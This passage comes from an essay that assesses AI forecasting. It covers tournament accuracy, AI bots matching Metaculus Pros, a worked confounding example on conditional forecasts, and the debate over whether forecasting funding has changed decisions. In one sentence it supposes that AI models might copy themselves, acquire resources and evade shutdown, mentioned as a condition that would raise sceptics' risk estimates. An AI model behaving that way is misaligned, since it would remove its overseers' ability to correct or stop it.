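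Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did in 2024.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and it didn't beat the trend algorithm. These algorithms are a harder test than the 50% baseline in Metaculus' review.

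In 2026, FRI's chief executive said most forecasters so far appeared to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. He thought the evidence was less clear for AI's adoption and effects on society.

The tournament's participants differed from the Metaculus crowd. FRI recruited them, and they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Metaculus users choose their own questions, can update whenever they like, and overlap heavily with a community that takes rapid AI progress seriously. The results show that forecasters with a good record on other subjects can still share a large error about AI. The same could be true of Metaculus users, but the tournament doesn't establish that it was. Their forecasts on the easier AGI question suggest that they made a similar error at first, since the median moved more than sixteen years earlier in about a year. The new median date then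 passed without the event, so there is no simple correction, such as always expecting AGI sooner than the crowd does.

A crowd's starting assumptions affect its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a survey whose respondents mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their pooled forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

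### Can anyone put a number on catastrophe?

Benchmark forecasts are eventually scored. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of AI catastrophe lack comparable support. Forecasters have no earlier civilisations that built superintelligent AI to count, as insurers count past crashes. They also have no theory that predicts the behaviour of advanced AI and the governments trying to control it as well as the laws of motion predict an asteroid's path. They must rely on their own judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

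Suppose, for example, that one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none happens. That outcome has a 37% chance if the first forecaster is right and a 90% chance if the second is, so the evidence favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

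FRI's own results strengthen the objection. In its tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle whose long-term estimates to trust. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with FRI's research director that covers a follow-up study of 22 people. One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and barely converged. FRI also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups closer, but on average the best one would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Karger conceded that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

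He replied that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway, usually without stating them. Members of Congress who hold a hearing on extinction risk from AI are already assuming that the risk is big enough to matter. Once people write down a number, others can say exactly where they disagree. The follow-up study found that the two groups gave surprisingly similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, for a cluster of terrible AI outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics also said they would raise their 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

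This is a good reason to collect the numbers, but it doesn't make them reliable enough for the multiplication in Aguirre's argument. If all eight billion people would die, a 25% chance means 2 billion expected deaths and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. A cheap safety test would be worth running at either figure, but a ban on a whole type of AI might be justified only at the higher one, and in that case Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds.

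### Have AI forecasters caught up?

Aguirre's prediction that AI systems would match Metaculus "very soon" came out on July 31, 2025. By then, Metaculus was already running regular contests between a team of ten Pros and a team of the best bots, AI programs that forecast without human help. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better.

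| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the table was widest in the last season before Aguirre's prediction, and a year later it had almost disappeared. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time. The best people still had an edge as individuals. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

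Aguirre had predicted only that AI would match Metaculus, whose Community Prediction scores below the Pros, so a bot team that performs as well as the Pros has probably passed his mark. Metaculus' own forecasters had expected this to take longer. Their median answer to *When will an AI program be better than humans* was August 2032 when administrators annulled the question.

A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the team of the ten best bots. A large crowd can forecast worse than a small, well-chosen team if enough of its members are weak.

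AI systems also took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots that ended in September. No AI had won the cup before, and two people had finished ahead of the best AI in the spring. On August 20, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind, although he also works with an AI forecasting company. One cup is weaker evidence than the team contests because it has only about fifty questions, and with many entrants the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled.

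The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, but the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its own comparisons are a small sample. Its better argument is that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. An AI that relies on public prices and crowd forecasts also couldn't easily replace them.

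The bots have shown their skill mostly on short-range questions. Typical examples in *FutureEval Spring Results* are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. Success on such questions is little evidence that bots, or human forecasters, can predict the date of AGI.

Aguirre told Greenberg that he wasn't sure anything could be much more accurate than Metaculus on complicated issues, so he expected AI's main advantage to be speed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. Aguirre originally wanted Metaculus to answer these "if we did X" questions.

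## Do public forecasts change decisions about AI?

Aguirre intended Metaculus to help FLI plan. When Filan asked him in February 2025 how useful it had been to FLI, he answered "surprisingly little". He said that once people have defined a question carefully, hardly anyone cares whether the answer is 70% or 80%, because almost no decision depends on the difference. The platform also seldom surprised him. He could think of very few cases where he had given something about a 90% chance and Metaculus had given it 10%.

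He still valued the work that comes before the forecast. To write a good question, people have to work out which decision they face, what they would need to know to make it, and which observable events would tell them. A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge reported a similar view in the discussion under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), an essay by the forecaster Marcus Abramovitch. The grantmaker had interviewed people while investigating a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost all of them saw good forecasts as something like a side effect. They thought the main benefit was that colleagues had to break down their reasoning and discuss their disagreements openly.

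This weakens the case for publishing forecasts. An organisation gets that benefit by writing its own questions, but someone who only reads the resulting forecast of 70% on a website gets very little of it.

### When does a probability change a choice?

Suppose a precaution costs $5 and fully prevents a loss of $100. Without it, the average loss is $100 times the probability of the loss, so the precaution is worth buying whenever that probability is above 5%. Raising a forecast from 1% to 10%, the difference Aguirre called huge, reverses the decision because the average loss rises from $1 to $10. Raising it from 70% to 80% doesn't affect the decision, since both are far above 5%.

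The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the loss it would prevent. If the precaution cost 75 and the loss were 100, the threshold would be 75%, and moving from 70% to 80% would reverse the choice. Many precautions against disasters cost much less than the loss, so their thresholds are low.

Some decisions have no single threshold and can be adjusted gradually as a forecast changes. Aguirre's example was a hedge fund, which can buy slightly more or less of something each time a probability moves. A health ministry can similarly adjust how many vaccine doses it orders. Decisions about AI are often closer to yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pass a law or release a model.

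Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the main funders of forecasting, reached a similar view. Its *Request for Proposals* gives the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election may be very important, but the change has no clear policy implications for most people. The funder preferred forecasts of a policy's effects, or of finer details such as hurricanes in a particular region.

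Aguirre did cite exceptions. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave war a much higher probability than most people did, and he thinks a few people left the country because of that forecast. He gave no names or numbers, so this is an anecdote, though a plausible one. Leaving home is disruptive, but staying in a war zone can be fatal, so someone might reasonably leave even if the probability of war is well below 50%.

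His other exception was the date of AGI. He said people in AI safety take the Metaculus forecast seriously, and that whether the date is 2030 or 2035 makes quite a big difference to what they think about. For example, a student who expects AGI in 2030 might skip a five-year doctorate that would make sense if AGI were coming in 2035. But Metaculus's date for the harder AGI question moved three years later and then back within two years, so a student who replanned after each move would have changed plans twice and returned to the original one.

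### Why officials rarely use the numbers

One obstacle, which Aguirre described in 2017, is that officials want certainty and distrust the numbers forecasters offer instead. Chevalier said that newcomers to Metaculus don't know what to do with a 75% forecast and can't judge it without knowing the assumptions behind it, just as nobody would trust a scientific article that printed only its results. Readers who wanted the reasoning, Chevalier said, had to go through 30 comments of 5,000 words each. Metaculus proposed collecting forecasters' main arguments and base rates (how often similar things have happened before) in a structured form, with language models doing some of the summarising.

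Officials also care who made the forecast. FRI's chief executive commented on Abramovitch's essay that platforms don't usually attract the experts policymakers rely on, so government reports can't easily cite the platforms. A good track record doesn't fully solve this, because an official who follows an anonymous crowd and turns out to be wrong can't defend the decision by citing a respected source.

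Someone also has to write a question that matters and can be resolved. A politician might want to know "Will the EU be thriving in 2030?", but nobody can resolve that. "Will EU output grow by at least 2% in 2030?" is easy to resolve but covers only a small part of the original question. Metaculus proposes combining the forecasts on many narrow questions into an index, a single weighted figure whose weights people can debate openly.

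Forecasters also tend to put too little work into important questions. A difficult question about AI policy might take days of research, but leaderboards usually give it about the same weight as an easy question about next month's news, so a forecaster who wants to rank high does better by spending a few minutes on each of a hundred questions. One commenter on Abramovitch's essay had written Metaculus questions to get answers they needed, but tended not to change their mind afterwards because so few people had forecast.

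### When a correct forecast gives the wrong advice

Aguirre wanted forecasts to answer "if we did X" questions, but a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show a policy's effect. It covers only the futures in which the policy passes, and those may differ from the others in ways the policy didn't cause.

Suppose a legislature will probably pass a strict AI safety rule only after a serious accident, which would also be a sign that AI systems are more dangerous than people had thought. In the invented numbers below, the rule halves the risk of a later disaster whether or not the accident happens.

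| | Chance of this case | Chance the rule passes | Disaster risk without the rule | Disaster risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 20% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| No accident | 80% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The rule passes in 20% of futures, and 80% of those include an accident. The correct forecast of disaster if the rule passes is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Only 5% of the futures where it doesn't pass include an accident. The correct forecast if it doesn't pass is therefore 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%.

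Passing the rule in every future would give a risk of 2.8%, half the 5.6% risk if it never passed. But a legislator who saw the forecasts of 8.2% and 2.9% would think the rule nearly triples the risk. The forecasters made no mistake, and the platform would give them good scores over many such questions. Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the accident, affects both the policy and the outcome.

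In this example, the legislator could ask for separate forecasts with and without an accident. In both cases, the forecast risk would be half as high with the rule as without it. Real policies have many such factors, and nobody can list them all. Each extra condition also makes the platform more likely to annul a question. An accident without the rule happens in only 4% of these futures, so the platform would annul that forecast 96% of the time.

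Chevalier set out several other ideas that Metaculus was considering:

- Ask about policies that someone has credibly committed to in advance, because a decision made long before the outcome is less likely to be a reaction to the same events.
- Split the question into stages. Forecasters first estimate how a policy would affect some early sign, such as the number of safety incidents that companies report, and then how that sign relates to the eventual outcome. An error at either stage would spoil the answer.
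- Ask directly how much difference the policy would make. This avoids confounding, but nobody ever observes the future in which the government chose differently, so the platform can't score the answers.
- Link many conditional forecasts in a tree, so that a reader can set one event to happen and see how the other probabilities change.

Chevalier also suggested tournaments for finding plausible policies or early signs that would greatly change the forecast of an important outcome. These could help people find the questions worth asking. But the AI rule above would do well in such a tournament because its two forecasts differ by 5.3 percentage points, even though the difference is in the wrong direction.

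Metaculus also wanted forecasters and decision-makers to write questions together, instead of giving forecasters a finished list. This is similar to what Aguirre found useful at FLI. He has called for tools that link forecasts to people's goals and options.

AI forecasters should make some of this cheaper and faster. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI could answer hundreds of narrow questions about one decision in an afternoon, and FRI's chief executive expects officials will be able to give it confidential documents to work from. These advantages don't remove confounding, so even a perfect AI forecaster would also give 8.2% and 2.9% for the ordinary conditional question about the AI rule.

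### What happened when people tried

FLI has tried to use forecasting for AI policy. At a two-day workshop in 2023, Metaculus's Pro Forecasters and experts from several organisations used forecasts and scenarios to compare ways of reducing AI risk. Aguirre gave Filan his "surprisingly little" verdict about two years later.

Metaculus has since worked with other groups. In February 2025 it reported on Threshold 2030, for which 30 economists and AI policy experts forecast AI's economic impact. That October it launched a $10,000 student contest with RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's published results cover 21 questions. The topics RAND mentions are North Korean nuclear tests, coups in Africa and Russian economic growth, not AI. RAND planned to contact some participants about career opportunities, including forecasting professionally for the organisation. The contest therefore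 served one of Aguirre's original aims, finding people who predict well, but RAND reported no decision that the forecasts had influenced.

The most ambitious attempt so far is Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which launched in 2026 with forecasts of how AI will affect American jobs. It is aimed at policymakers, educators, employers and people planning careers. Metaculus partnered with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation, and the hub's advisers included staff from the OECD, the European Commission and Maine's community colleges.

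At the launch, Metaculus highlighted that forecasters expected US employment to fall by about 3% over the next decade, while the US government projected growth of about 3%. Metaculus attributed the difference to expectations about AI.

The data published by Metaculus on December 5, 2026 show a less clear-cut disagreement. The median forecast, from 61 people, was a fall of 2.2% by 2035, but the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from a fall of 11.3% to a rise of 4.5%, a range that includes the government's projected 3% rise. When forecasters assumed that AI would stay at roughly its 2026 abilities, their median was a rise of 0.7%, which closes a little over half of the remaining gap with the government's projection. The rest could come from today's AI spreading through the economy, or from a disagreement with the government about something else. The conditional forecast may also be confounded,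 because AI might stagnate in the same futures where investment collapses and jobs disappear for other reasons.

Whether such numbers are useful depends on the decision. Metaculus's first results predicted a 17.2% decline in the most exposed occupations by 2035. In the December data, the Hub's figure for the most vulnerable jobs, an average of the three occupations with the worst forecasts, was a decline of only 9.6%. A college choosing whether to expand nursing or programming would probably make the same choice with either set of forecasts, since nursing grows by 11.8% in the December data and software development shrinks by 10.4%. But the two sets would support quite different decisions about how many programming teachers to keep.

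Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, discussed the results with Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare in *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (2026). The Hub has had expert advisers and some publicity, but Metaculus doesn't identify any budget, law or course that someone changed because of it. The Hub launched this year, so it has had little time to influence such decisions.

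The best public example of a forecast affecting a decision about AI comes from FRI. Participants in its 2022 tournament expected AI to reach near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but didn't think this progress would settle their disagreements about AI's impact. According to FRI's chief executive, these findings partly inspired Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better benchmarks, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. But the tournament wasn't an open platform, because FRI recruited the participants, and the funder already believed in forecasting.

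### Was it worth the money?

Metaculus received most of its known grants from Open Philanthropy, which listed five totalling $11.88 million. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* dates the largest, $5.5 million, to May 2022 and gives its purpose as better planning tools for the funder, its grantees and many others. Platform grants of $3 million and $2.75 million followed in April 2023 and April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. The funder hoped that these, too, would help organisations make better decisions. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 for a tournament on AI and $532,400 for tournaments between language models and people.

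Abramovitch thinks donors should stop funding forecasting. He ranked first on Manifold for about a year and has made money on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimates that funders connected with effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on it. He argues that donors should be able to point to results for that much money, as they can with hens moved out of cages or the roughly 200,000 lives he credits a malaria charity with saving. He knows of hardly any forecast that demonstrably improved an important decision.

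He also compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, because fans of both look for problems their tool might solve. If forecasts were valuable, he says, most of the money would pay teams to answer important questions, but most has gone to platforms and software. He suspects that the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part of the community's culture. Someone who moves an estimate from 57% to 53% feels that they have improved the world's knowledge, even if nobody will use either number.

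Abramovitch's $100 million figure is a rough total. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, objected that the centre had never received the millions he attributed to it, and he agreed to correct this. His argument would be only slightly weaker if the true figure were $80 million, because his complaint is about the lack of results.

In the longest reply, FRI's chief executive said that FRI's work had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable, and that FRI had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. He compared FRI to organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread among so many users that they are hard to measure. He also admitted that forecasting's impact had been far from what he had hoped.

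The Swift Centre's representative said it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but couldn't give details of the AI work. FRI and the Swift Centre both have a direct interest in the outcome. FRI depends on grants for forecasting research, and Abramovitch estimates that it has received tens of millions of dollars. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from clients who want help with decisions, and its representative thinks funders have neglected this kind of work.

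Their claims may well be true. Companies and security agencies have good reasons to keep such work private, and a small improvement could pay for all of it. If forecasts made $10 billion of AI spending 1% more effective, the improvement would be worth $100 million, and hardly anyone would notice it. But outsiders can't check whether the advice changed anything, or whether any change was for the better. One economist in the discussion was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be much better evidence than either side has now.

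FRI and the Swift Centre were describing confidential work for particular clients, so even if every success they reported is real, it does little to support Aguirre's case for open platforms. The Swift Centre's representative agreed with Abramovitch that platforms and research had probably received too much money. The representative would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep core platforms like Metaculus running as a public good, far less than any of Metaculus's three platform grants. One of the centre's forecasters, writing in a personal capacity, liked Metaculus but thought it had received a lot of money without clearly changing much.

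The same forecaster asked why *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that experienced forecasters helped to write, shouldn't count as a success. It reached a wide audience, including, the forecaster believed, the US vice president. If it changed minds in government, it did so with a story about how one event might lead to the next, which is closer to Aguirre's list of steps to nuclear war than to the median forecast on a question page.

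Coefficient Giving decided to close its Forecasting Fund before Abramovitch published his essay. The fund gave out $15.9 million in 2025, by one commenter's count, and had planned another $8 million to $10 million for projects using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. On February 25, 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down and would probably support fewer of those projects. The fund became inactive on March 30. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, so the closure isn't evidence that it agreed with Abramovitch. It still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, including one for AI. Abramovitch expects those grants to total at least $5 million a year in 2026 and 2027.

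Metaculus can therefore still apply for grants, but it now has to compete with other ways of making AI go well. It also earns money from businesses, which can use Metaculus' *Forecasting Platform* to hire its Pros, run tournaments or set up a private version of the site. It isn't clear how its income now divides between grants and sales. Paying customers bring a decision they care about, which most public questions lack, but a customer with a private site doesn't have to show anyone else the forecasts.
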